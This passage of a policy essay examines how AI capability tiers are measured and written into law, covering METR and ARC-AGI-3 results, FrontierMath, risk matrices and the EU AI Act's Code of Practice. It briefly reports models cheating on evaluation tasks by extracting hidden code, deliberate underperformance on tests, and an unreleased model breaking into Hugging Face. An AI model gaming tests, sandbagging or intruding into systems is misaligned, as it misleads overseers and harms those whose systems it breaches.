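| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

The estimate changes so much because few tasks are long enough to challenge a strong model. When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks.

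The first row alone does not settle the matter. Its whole confidence interval is below 50 hours, but that interval is calculated under a single scoring rule. It covers the uncertainty from having a limited number of tasks and attempts, and leaves out the much larger uncertainty about what counts as success. A company and a regulator could therefore agree on what the model did in every attempt and still disagree about the licence.

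METR's standard method is sensible for measuring how much honest work a model can do. A regulator worried about cyberattacks might see it differently, since extracting hidden code from a test system is a kind of hacking. METR also believes that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat, so a tester could change the result by rewriting the instructions.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores and on the long-term trend in AI progress. That conclusion was probably reasonable, but it was a matter of judgement, and the other test scores came from OpenAI.

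### GPT-6 Astra and the choice of harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. A model plays through a harness, which is software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

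Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, so whether it passed a legal threshold of 80% would depend on the harness. Reasoning effort also affected the result. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 54.8% at high effort, so it would pass a 50% threshold only at the higher of these two settings. Under the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting.

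According to ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, the Standard harness compares companies' models on equal terms, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. A regulator deciding whether a model is dangerous would care more about the Provider Adapter result, because criminals will use whatever setup works best.

Legal duties would also change what developers want from a test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company, puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low marks, found that the official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. Changing both raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had good reason to look for the problem, because a low score was embarrassing. If a law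 had attached expensive duties to a score of 25%, OpenAI could have left the harness alone and truthfully reported 13.3%. A rule could deal with the most obvious version of this by requiring developers to test with at least the settings they offer their own customers.

Scores are often repeated without details of how the models were tested. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison used Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison without warning readers about the different setups.

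Comparisons with people need as much care. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level of a game, took the median number of moves among those who finished it. The median excludes people who gave up, so it represents a typical successful player. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize says that humans can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, because the score also depends on the number of moves. A law that set its threshold at "human performance" could therefore mean either 48% or 100%.

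### The short life of a hard test

Even a well-run test may not stay useful for long. In July 2025, Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), Epoch's sample page once said that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Fourteen months after the release, AI had solved every problem at least once, and Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

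| Model | Score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | About 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

The jump from 38% to 83% is partly due to changes in the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If the official answers to all 19 had been wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the original test. A law with a 70% threshold might then have exempted every possible model. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes an earlier fault in the marking software, which led Epoch to re-mark old answers. A regulator would need a policy on whether a new mark can change a model's tier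 retrospectively.

The test is also small. Epoch bases its scores on 41 of the remaining problems, which it keeps private, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points. Astra's score of 97.6% means it solved 40 problems, and Claude Fable 5's 90.2% means it solved 37. When GPT-5 Pro set its record of 13%, it led Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by one problem, a lead that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* calls statistically insignificant. A three-month delay or a large fine shouldn't depend on a difference that small.

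A model can also reach a correct answer using a skill the problem wasn't meant to test. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, told QbitAI's readers that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's method was close to his own.

 A test that marks only the final answer can't tell the two apart.

A developer's access to the test questions could also inflate its model's score. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch then used for Tier 4 scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* found no sign that this helped. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The previous record, GPT-5.2 Pro's 31%, was 15 of 48 problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*.

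Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a newer, much harder test of 68 problems that no mathematician had solved by August 2026, with a computing budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two and the other four models solved none, so the test can't yet rank those four. Astra solved five when Epoch allowed it bigger budgets and repeated attempts, so a legal test would have to fix the budget as well as the questions.

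A statute that names a particular test will go out of date quickly. It would be safer to name the ability that matters and let an agency replace the tests.

### Choosing a tier under uncertainty

A regulator who can't tell which of two tiers a model belongs in still has to choose one. Choosing a tier that is too high (over-classification) wastes money on safeguards or delays a useful product. Choosing one that is too low (under-classification) allows harm that the safeguards would have prevented. Let C_over and C_under be the losses from these mistakes, and let p be the probability that the model belongs in the higher tier.

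Choosing the higher tier is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_over. Choosing the lower tier is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_under. The higher tier is the better choice when

(1 − p) × C_over < p × C_under

Adding p × C_over to both sides gives C_over < p × (C_over + C_under). The regulator should therefore choose the higher tier when

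p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

If wrongly placing a model in the higher tier costs as much as wrongly placing it in the lower one, the regulator should choose the higher tier when the chance that the model belongs there is above 50%. Usually the costs differ. Suppose the higher tier requires a filter for questions about biological weapons. An unnecessary filter wastes $50 million, while leaving out a necessary one causes a net loss of $2 billion. The cut-off is then 50 / (50 + 2,000), or about 2.4%. If the regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the model belongs in the higher tier, the expected cost of requiring the filter is $45 million and the expected cost of not requiring it is $200 million. It should require the filter, even though the model probably doesn't need one. This is the best argument for the precautionary designations that Anthropic and OpenAI made.

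Suppose the higher tier instead requires a six-month delay. An unnecessary delay costs the company and its customers $6 billion, and a necessary one still saves $2 billion. The cut-off rises to 6 / (6 + 2), or 75%. At a probability of 10%, the expected cost is $5.4 billion for delaying the model and $200 million for releasing it, so the regulator should allow the release. The same evidence supports requiring the filter but not the delay. A law that puts both duties in a single tier would prevent the regulator from requiring only the filter.

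Applying the rule requires a probability, but "we can't rule it out" could mean 1%, which is too low to justify even the filter, or 40%. Companies that make precautionary designations should publish a rough probability so that outsiders can see how cautious they are being.

The rule also stops being useful when C_under, the cost of under-classification, is very large. If under-classification would cost $1 trillion and over-classification $1 billion, the cut-off is about 0.1%. No current test could show that a frontier model's probability of belonging in the top tier is below 0.1%, so every frontier model would go into that tier and the tiers would no longer distinguish between them. C_under should include only harm that the safeguards would prevent, because harm that would happen anyway is no reason to require them.

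### What ordered tiers leave out

Tiers rank things without recording how far apart they are. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox studied the consequences in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A risk matrix is a grid with grades of probability along one side, grades of severity along the other, and a rating in each cell. Many companies and public bodies use one.

In a hypothetical simple matrix, a probability of 10% a year or more counts as high, and so does harm of $100 million or more. A risk is in tier 1 if neither is high, tier 2 if one is, and tier 3 if both are. The figures below are invented.

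| Risk | Yearly probability | Harm if it happens | Expected yearly harm | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot leaks a shop's customer data | 11% | $1 million | $0.11 million | 2 |
| Medical chatbot gives bad advice | 9% | $90 million | $8.1 million | 1 |
| AI error stops a payment system | 12% | $110 million | $13.2 million | 3 |
| AI-assisted attack on a power grid | 1% | $50 billion | $500 million | 2 |

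The data leak and the grid attack are both in tier 2, even though the attack's expected harm is over 4,500 times greater. The leak also ranks above the medical chatbot, and the payment failure ranks above the grid attack, so anyone who spent a safety budget from the top tier down would start with the wrong risk.

Cox showed that risk matrices in general have these faults. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. When severe events are rare and mild ones are common, its ratings can be worse than random. AI risks probably follow this pattern, because chatbots make small mistakes every day while catastrophes are expected to be rare.

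A capability scale measures only one thing, so it can't reverse an order in this way, but it still gives the same level to a model that barely reaches a threshold and one far above it. Kasirzadeh also warns that several models, each below the threshold for catastrophic risk, could exceed it together.

Tiers are still convenient for assigning duties, since a company either installs a filter or doesn't. But a regulator should keep the underlying estimates and use them, rather than the tier numbers, to decide where to send inspectors.

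### Capability, risk and the baseline

Even a perfect capability test would measure hazard, not risk. Ziosi and colleagues argue that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often fit poorly with established risk management, and may undermine it. In the established process, an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable before it analyses the risks, and considers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

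Defenders of capability thresholds can reply that any estimated probability of catastrophe is partly a guess, because nobody has good data on how often people will use AI to attempt one, while testers can at least repeat a capability test. I think this supports using capability to decide when a developer must do a full risk assessment, and using the assessment to decide which safeguards the developer needs.

 

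Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what exists without it. Assessing it also requires a baseline, and companies have chosen different ones. Kasirzadeh notes that the first version of Anthropic's policy counted only devastation that a model directly caused and that wouldn't have happened without it. OpenAI's 2025 framework compares a model's help with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. The test in Meta's 2025 framework is whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model that only matches one already on the market might not qualify.

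Suppose a group of novices has a 1% chance of making a weapon with a search engine, a 4% chance with the best existing model and a 5% chance with a new one. The new model adds four percentage points over the search engine but only one over the best existing model. If each of the next five models adds another point, the novices' chance rises to 10%, even though every developer can say that its model made little difference.

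A fixed baseline prevents this, but it can make a company responsible for a danger the company can't reduce. Withholding a model does little good if criminals can use an equally capable rival model. The fixed baseline is better for deciding whether the whole industry needs safeguards, and the moving one is better for deciding whether to withhold a particular model. Even then, a rival model should count only if it will remain available. Its developer can add filters later if the model runs on the developer's own servers, but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

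### Repairs

Risk modellers try to connect capability to harm by estimating each step between them. For example, if 100 people a year try to use a model for a biological attack, and the model raises each person's chance of success by a quarter of a percentage point, it adds an expected 0.25 attacks a year. If the average attack does $10 billion of harm, that is $2.5 billion a year in expected harm, and a filter that stops four attempts in five would prevent $2 billion of it. Applying the misclassification rule requires this kind of figure.

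Any of these inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten, and the errors multiply. Even so, experts who disagree about the total can check whether they differ on the number of attackers or the quality of the filter, whereas they may never find the source of a disagreement about whether a model's help is "significant".

The estimate is of little use until someone decides how much risk is too much. Developers have mostly avoided deciding, which is one reason Stelling and colleagues scored them so low. A legislature could set an explicit tolerance, for example that no model may add more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Politicians may prefer the word "acceptable" because any number would be controversial, but then companies, which nobody elected, would have to decide what the word means.

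Safety margins allow for errors in the tests. Suppose the legal threshold is a time horizon of 50 hours, better elicitation could triple a measured horizon, and horizons double between one round of tests and the next. The regulator could set an alert at 50 / (3 × 2), or about 8 hours. All three of METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are above that, so the alert would apply regardless of the argument about cheating. But a wide margin also covers models that pose no danger, so it suits only light duties, such as running more tests.

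Outside audits address the separate problem of developers evaluating their own models. Current practice is far from a formal audit, as METR's study of GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change the study's conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the study as robust formal oversight.

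In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit deserves. The first level reflects the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second gives auditors more private information and covers the whole company, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level. Neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet, so no auditor could satisfy a law that required proof against deception today.

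Audit findings also go out of date, sometimes within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. If a model's legal tier depends on an audit finding, the tier should lapse when the finding does.

An auditor can confirm that a company ran a test correctly even if the test measures the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own measures instead of just checking the company's. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they assess.

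## How do the EU, Canada and China write tiers into their rules?

The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sorts AI systems into tiers by what people use them for, and general-purpose models into separate tiers by how advanced they are. A product can be in a high tier of one set and a low tier of the other, and the duties under each set may fall on different companies.

The second grading is so far the clearest route for bringing capability levels into law, because the voluntary code that accompanies it commits developers to define tiers by what their models can do. Canada instead sorts its government's automated decisions into four impact levels, and China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 grades the risks of AI.

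### Four tiers of use

| Tier | Examples | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring of individuals; manipulating people's behaviour; live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for the police | A ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| High-risk | Recruitment, education, health, critical infrastructure, law enforcement | Requirements on quality, transparency, human oversight and safety, and an assessment before sale |
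| Transparency-only | Generating images, sound or video, including deepfakes | Users must know that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal | Spam filters, video games | No duties |

A developer finds a product's tier by looking up its purpose, so nobody has to measure capability. A small statistical model that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while a far more capable model that filters spam is not. This avoids nearly all the testing problems of capability thresholds.

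This also makes a product's tier depend heavily on how the seller describes it. A company might market a general assistant for sorting documents, which recruiters then use to rank CVs. Critics also object that many high-risk systems need no outside assessment. The company that decides its product's tier often checks its own compliance as well.

### Two tiers of general-purpose model

Classifying AI by use doesn't work for a model that does thousands of things. After ChatGPT became popular, the EU's legislators added a separate classification for general-purpose models, with two training-compute thresholds. The lower threshold comes from Commission guidance, summarised in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, and the upper one is in the Act itself.

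| Model | Class | Main duties of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10^23 FLOP, and able to generate language | General-purpose | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| Over 10^25 FLOP | Presumed to be general-purpose with systemic risk | All of those, plus testing, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and cybersecurity |

The EU AI Act defines the upper tier of models by capability and uses compute as a proxy. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model belongs in that tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that passes 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them.

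The count is cumulative. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations is below the threshold. If its developer later trains it with another 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the presumption applies.

The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so the two weeks may start before the model exists.

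A presumption based on compute will put some models in the wrong tier, and the Act has a remedy for each kind of mistake. If a model is put in too high a tier, its developer can rebut the classification by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it doesn't present a systemic risk, as *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains. The burden of proof is on the developer, so a model stays in the higher tier when there is doubt. A law of this kind would therefore have covered the uncertain cases at Anthropic and OpenAI.

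If a model is classified too low, the Commission can place it in the upper class by designation, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, using criteria in an annex to the Act (myctrl.tools, *Article 52.4*). It can also designate a model that its developer should have reported but didn't. The Act's recital on designation, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires an overall assessment of whether the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those above the threshold. The criteria include the quality and size of the training data and how many people and businesses use the model, so a model that was cheap to train could qualify if it had hundreds of millions of users.

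The weak point of rebuttal is that a developer has to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but Article 51, in the version of 27 July 2026, doesn't specify a test for doing so. The Commission can add benchmarks. Until it does, a developer and an official could dispute every choice of test, harness and comparison model, and most cases will depend on compute by default.

### A hiring tool under both gradings

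Suppose a company in Milan sells a tool that ranks job applicants, built on a frontier model that another company trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The table compares this case with three variations.

| Product | Tier by use | Tier by model |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks applicants, built on a frontier model | High-risk | Systemic risk |
| Ranks applicants, built on a small specialised model | High-risk | None |
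| Filters spam, built on a frontier model | Minimal | Systemic risk |
| Filters spam, built on a small specialised model | Minimal | None |

The Milan company has the duties in the second column. It has to check the tool's quality, explain how it works, make sure a person can oversee it, and have it assessed. The model's developer has the duties in the third column, such as testing whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into computer networks.

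Neither set of duties can replace the other. Testing the underlying model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or hacking a bank, won't reveal that the hiring tool marks down women who took time off to raise children, and testing the tool for bias won't reveal those capabilities. The Milan company still needs some information from the developer, because it can't see how the model was trained. Developers that sign the code of practice promise to answer necessary requests for such information within 14 days.

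This example also shows the advantage of using two scales. With a single scale, the legislature would have had to rank a biased hiring tool against a model that can hack, and then apply the same sort of duty to both.

The two halves of the law take effect at different times, though. The duties on models have applied since August 2025. Most of the duties on high-risk uses were due on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. For now, the model's developer must plan for catastrophes, while the tool that rejects job applicants is classed as "high-risk" but the duties that go with that label don't yet apply. Ordinary laws on discrimination and data protection still cover the tool.

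### Could a capability test replace the compute line?

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, has looked for better ways to decide which models belong in the upper tier. In October 2025 the Commission released six studies by outside experts on compute, capability, modified models, safety tests and reach (European Commission, 2025).

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) offer the most direct replacement in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. They combine each model's results on a set of existing benchmarks into one score and compare it with a reference model's score. Their study is advice and doesn't represent the Commission's position.

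To set the weights, they use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of results that accounts for most of the variation between models. Earlier research had found that three such combinations explained 97% of the differences in benchmark results, and that the first of them looked like general ability. Hobbhahn and colleagues worked through an example with over 30 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GPQA-diamond (hard science questions), the most difficult level of MATH, and HumanEval (short programming tasks). With results written as fractions, the formula is

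score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

They used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model, which gives a threshold of 0.99. Suppose a model gets 70% on MMLU-Pro, 45% on GPQA-diamond, 50% on MATH and 85% on HumanEval. The four terms are 1.82, 1.47, 1.15 and 1.68, which add up to 6.12. Subtracting 5.25 leaves 0.87, so the model is below the threshold. If the developer raises the GPQA-diamond result by four percentage points, the score rises to just over 1.00 and the model moves up a tier.

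That is a small change on which to base a set of legal duties, but any threshold has this problem, and with the formula, two officials with the same test results will at least reach the same answer. The formula also measures capability more directly than compute does, because a developer with excellent training data can get a more capable model from the same number of operations, and a benchmark will show the difference.

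Hobbhahn and colleagues would test models in stages to save money. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would stay in the lower class without further testing. The next stage uses the science and mathematics tests, with illustrative cut-offs of 40% and 45%. Only models that pass both stages would take the expensive tests, in which they work as agents on software and machine learning problems. A specialist model with poor general knowledge but exceptional hacking ability would be screened out at the first stage, so the Commission would have to move it to the higher class by designation.

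A developer might also make its model underperform on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that low scores would embarrass the developer in front of customers, and they propose three firmer protections: the regulator would specify how to run each test, developers could not train on the test questions, and the regulator's result would count if it was much better than the developer's using the developer's stated method. The last protection matters most, given how much two settings changed OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-3.

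The benchmarks would need frequent replacement. Hobbhahn and colleagues call a test saturated when the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum. They thought HumanEval might already have been saturated by May 2025, months before their study came out. They recommend revising the tests, the threshold and the instructions every six months.

### A class that moves with the frontier

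Raising the threshold every six months could move a model out of the upper class because its rivals improved, even though it can still do everything it could do before.

This follows from the Act's definition, which is relative to the most advanced models of the time. In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission expected membership of the class to change with the state of the art and with society's adaptation to more advanced models. Adaptation is a good reason to relax the rules for some risks but not others. If a model finds flaws in software and companies repair them, the same model is less dangerous two years later. But the release of better models doesn't make people resistant to a new virus.

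The EU's compute threshold stays at 10^25 floating-point operations while training runs grow, so it catches more models every year. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the code of practice said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they wrote it assuming only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the systemic-risk duties. They thought the threshold might have been appropriate when the Act passed and it covered a handful of models, but warned that it could soon stop matching the intended group.

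So the legal definition stops covering old models while the proxy keeps adding new ones. The gap between them will widen unless the Commission raises the threshold or many companies rebut the presumption. A legislature that cares about hazard could avoid both problems by defining the tier by a fixed capability, such as useful help with a biological weapon, however many models reach it.

Other studies in the collection propose adding a second criterion to capability. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* suggests two triggers, one based on capability and one on safety test results, though it describes the available safety tests as still in development. The study of reach, summarised in CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, would count users, on the grounds that a widely used model can influence a whole society. Counting users would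 help identify harm that capability tests overlook. A mediocre model that gives slightly bad medical advice to 200 million people may do more damage than a highly capable one with a thousand users.

*A framework for general-purpose AI model categorisation* applies a capability scale to the lower line. It grades models in four areas of mental ability, including comprehension and logical reasoning, and combines the results to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Even the compute line is harder to apply than it seems. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* compares two ways to estimate training compute, one from the hardware and one from the size of the model, and finds that compute is difficult to estimate for complex designs and that undeclared training runs are difficult to verify.

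### Capability tiers in the Code of Practice

The Act describes the duties of systemic-risk developers in general terms, and independent experts supplied the details in July 2025. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each company that signs the code to write a safety framework that includes capability tiers. Many companies had already written safety frameworks voluntarily.

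Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. Samwald and colleagues add that following the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance. The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek aren't on the list, but the Act still applies to them if they offer their models in the EU.

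The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company must define measurable tiers in terms of capabilities, though it may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

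A company might define these tiers for cyberattacks. The example is invented.

| Tier | What the model can do | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exploit known flaws in poorly protected systems | Training the model to refuse harmful requests |
| 2 | Find and exploit unknown flaws in ordinary systems | Filters, and identity checks for advanced tools |
| 3 | Do the same in well-protected systems without human help | Access for vetted users only, and isolated testing |

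Suppose the company's best model is in tier 1. The framework must outline the safeguards for each tier and estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds tier 1. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but the company must give its assumptions. Most voluntary policies lacked this requirement, which is useful because a regulator who knows that three developers expect to reach tier 2 next spring can prepare.

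Next, the company chooses 50 practice break-ins as a test and decides that a model that completes 30 of them is in tier 2. Samwald and colleagues also require a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and people getting round the safeguards. If the company sets the margin at five break-ins, it must treat a model that completes at least 25 as tier 2. A new model completes 27, so the company must treat it as tier 2.

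The company may now go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or soon won't be, it must take measures first. It can add the tier 2 safeguards, restrict who gets the model, hold it back, or withdraw it if it is already on sale. Then it must repeat the whole assessment.

A company can still release a model that reaches a tier if adequate safety and security measures are in place, as OpenAI did with Astra. METR's template for such frameworks, which the code doesn't prescribe, defines an unacceptable tier as one where the risk would be unacceptable without those measures.

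Before the model goes on sale, the company must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report has to justify the claim that the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It also has to describe how the company ran and scored each test and how it elicited the model's capabilities, and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. An official who received GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores in such a report would see that they came from different harnesses.

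The code gives outside testers better terms than METR had with OpenAI. Once a model is on the market, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. A company normally can't delay publication of the testers' findings for more than 30 business days, and can't retaliate against testers who follow the rules.

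### Who decides what is acceptable?

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that the main benefit of the tiers is that companies have to commit to which capabilities would be unacceptable before they have a finished model and a launch date. The article also points out that most current practice only compares test results with capability thresholds, whereas signatories to the code have to estimate the actual risk.

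The estimate need not be very informative. Samwald and colleagues accept a number, a probability distribution, a word such as "moderate", or a risk matrix. Cox's work suggests that a risk matrix could misrank a company's risks.

A more serious weakness is that, as CSET notes, developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and they may differ. One signatory could put its tier 2 at 30 break-ins out of 50 and a rival could put it at 45. Both tiers would be measurable, and both companies could keep their promises while selling equally capable models with different safeguards. The AI Office can question a company's reasoning, but the code doesn't set a common number for it to enforce.

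The companies can also revise their tiers. They must give each revision a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why, and send the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of its confirmation. This creates the record of changes that Stelling and colleagues wanted. But a company can still move a threshold when its own model is close to it, because the rules on updates don't require companies to judge a model already in testing by the old version. CSET is more confident that setting tiers beforehand prevents this. Much will depend on whether the AI Office objects to poor explanations.

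There is a case for leaving the thresholds to the companies, but only as a first stage. The companies know best what their models can do, and the history of their frameworks suggests that an official threshold written in 2025 would have needed rewriting by 2026. Once the AI Office has read a few years of reports, it will know which tests predict trouble and which companies set their tiers too high, and could start publishing minimum thresholds.

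The security rules also exempt signatories from protecting a model against theft if it is less capable than one that anybody can already download. This is reasonable here, because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. But marginal risk is then judged against a baseline that moves, so a single powerful open release could lower the security duties for every weaker model at once.

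### Enforcement, and models that stay inside the company

The duties on general-purpose models had no real enforcement in their first year. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. These powers distinguish the EU's tiers from the companies' own levels, where a company that broke a promise usually faced embarrassment at worst.

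The powers may not apply to a model that never goes on sale. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act covers only models placed on the EU market, and excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

The exclusion spares laboratories from reporting every experiment. But the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and a company could dangerously speed up its own research with a model it never sells.

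The code narrows the gap by having signatories promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to run quick tests at chosen points, such as each time training compute reaches a certain amount. They must also tell the AI Office how they use a model to build and test other models. But these promises only concern models that a company intends to sell or has sold. A developer that trains a model only for its own staff, and never sells it, has a strong argument that it has no obligations. A legislature that wants to cover such models would have to make its rules apply at training or internal use, and then exempt ordinary experiments.

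### Changing the lists and the numbers

Critics of the Act say that fixed lists are rigid. If a new use of AI affects people's lives as much as recruitment does but fits none of the listed categories, its developer owes none of the high-risk duties until someone changes the list, however much harm the product does. A harmless product that does match a category still has to go through the full process.

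The list of high-risk uses can change. The European Commission (2025) notes that it must review the list every year and that it can amend some parts of the Act without a new law. The table shows how each part can change.

| Part of the Act | How it can change |
|---|---|
| List of high-risk uses | The Commission can amend it, after a review each year |
| Compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP | The Commission must amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art |
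| Benchmarks for high-impact capabilities | The Commission can add them |
| Criteria for designating a model | The Commission can update them |
| Most of the rest, including the start dates | Parliament and Council have to pass a new law |

This division is sensible because Parliament and the Council decide that recruitment tools and frontier models should have special duties, while officials keep the technical details current. A list is also clearer than a rule covering "any system with serious effects on people". The Milan company can read the list to see whether the duties apply to it, whereas under the vaguer rule it would have to pay for legal advice that would still be uncertain.

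Article 51 obliges the Commission to update the compute threshold when algorithms or hardware improve enough to make it outdated. In July 2026, two years after the Act entered into force, the threshold was still 10^25. The Commission may believe the threshold still serves its purpose, or it may be waiting for a capability test that can replace it. The number of frontier models has grown in the meantime, and the chairs of the code had already warned that the threshold might not last.

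The Digital Omnibus shows that the full legislative route can postpone duties under the AI Act, but can also disadvantage companies that prepare for them. The European Commission justified its proposal by citing 2025 consultations that had revealed difficulties in applying the Act. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due. Whatever the merits of the delay, it left companies that had waited better off than those that had spent money to meet the original deadline, which is a bad incentive for a regulator to create.

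The same law also extended the top tier by banning AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review. Legal scholars had argued that tools for making non-consensual intimate images belonged in a stricter tier than the original Act gave them, and the legislature eventually went further by imposing a ban. The list could therefore be amended, but the gap lasted for over two years.

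The delay came from the difficulty of turning the high-risk tier's duties into something companies could do, not from sorting systems into tiers. It was already clear that recruitment was on the high-risk list, so a better definition of the tier would not have helped.

### Scoring a decision

Canada's scheme for automated government decisions uses a questionnaire instead of a list. The answers produce a score that determines which of four impact levels applies. Unlike a list, a questionnaire can grade uses that nobody had thought of when the rule was written.

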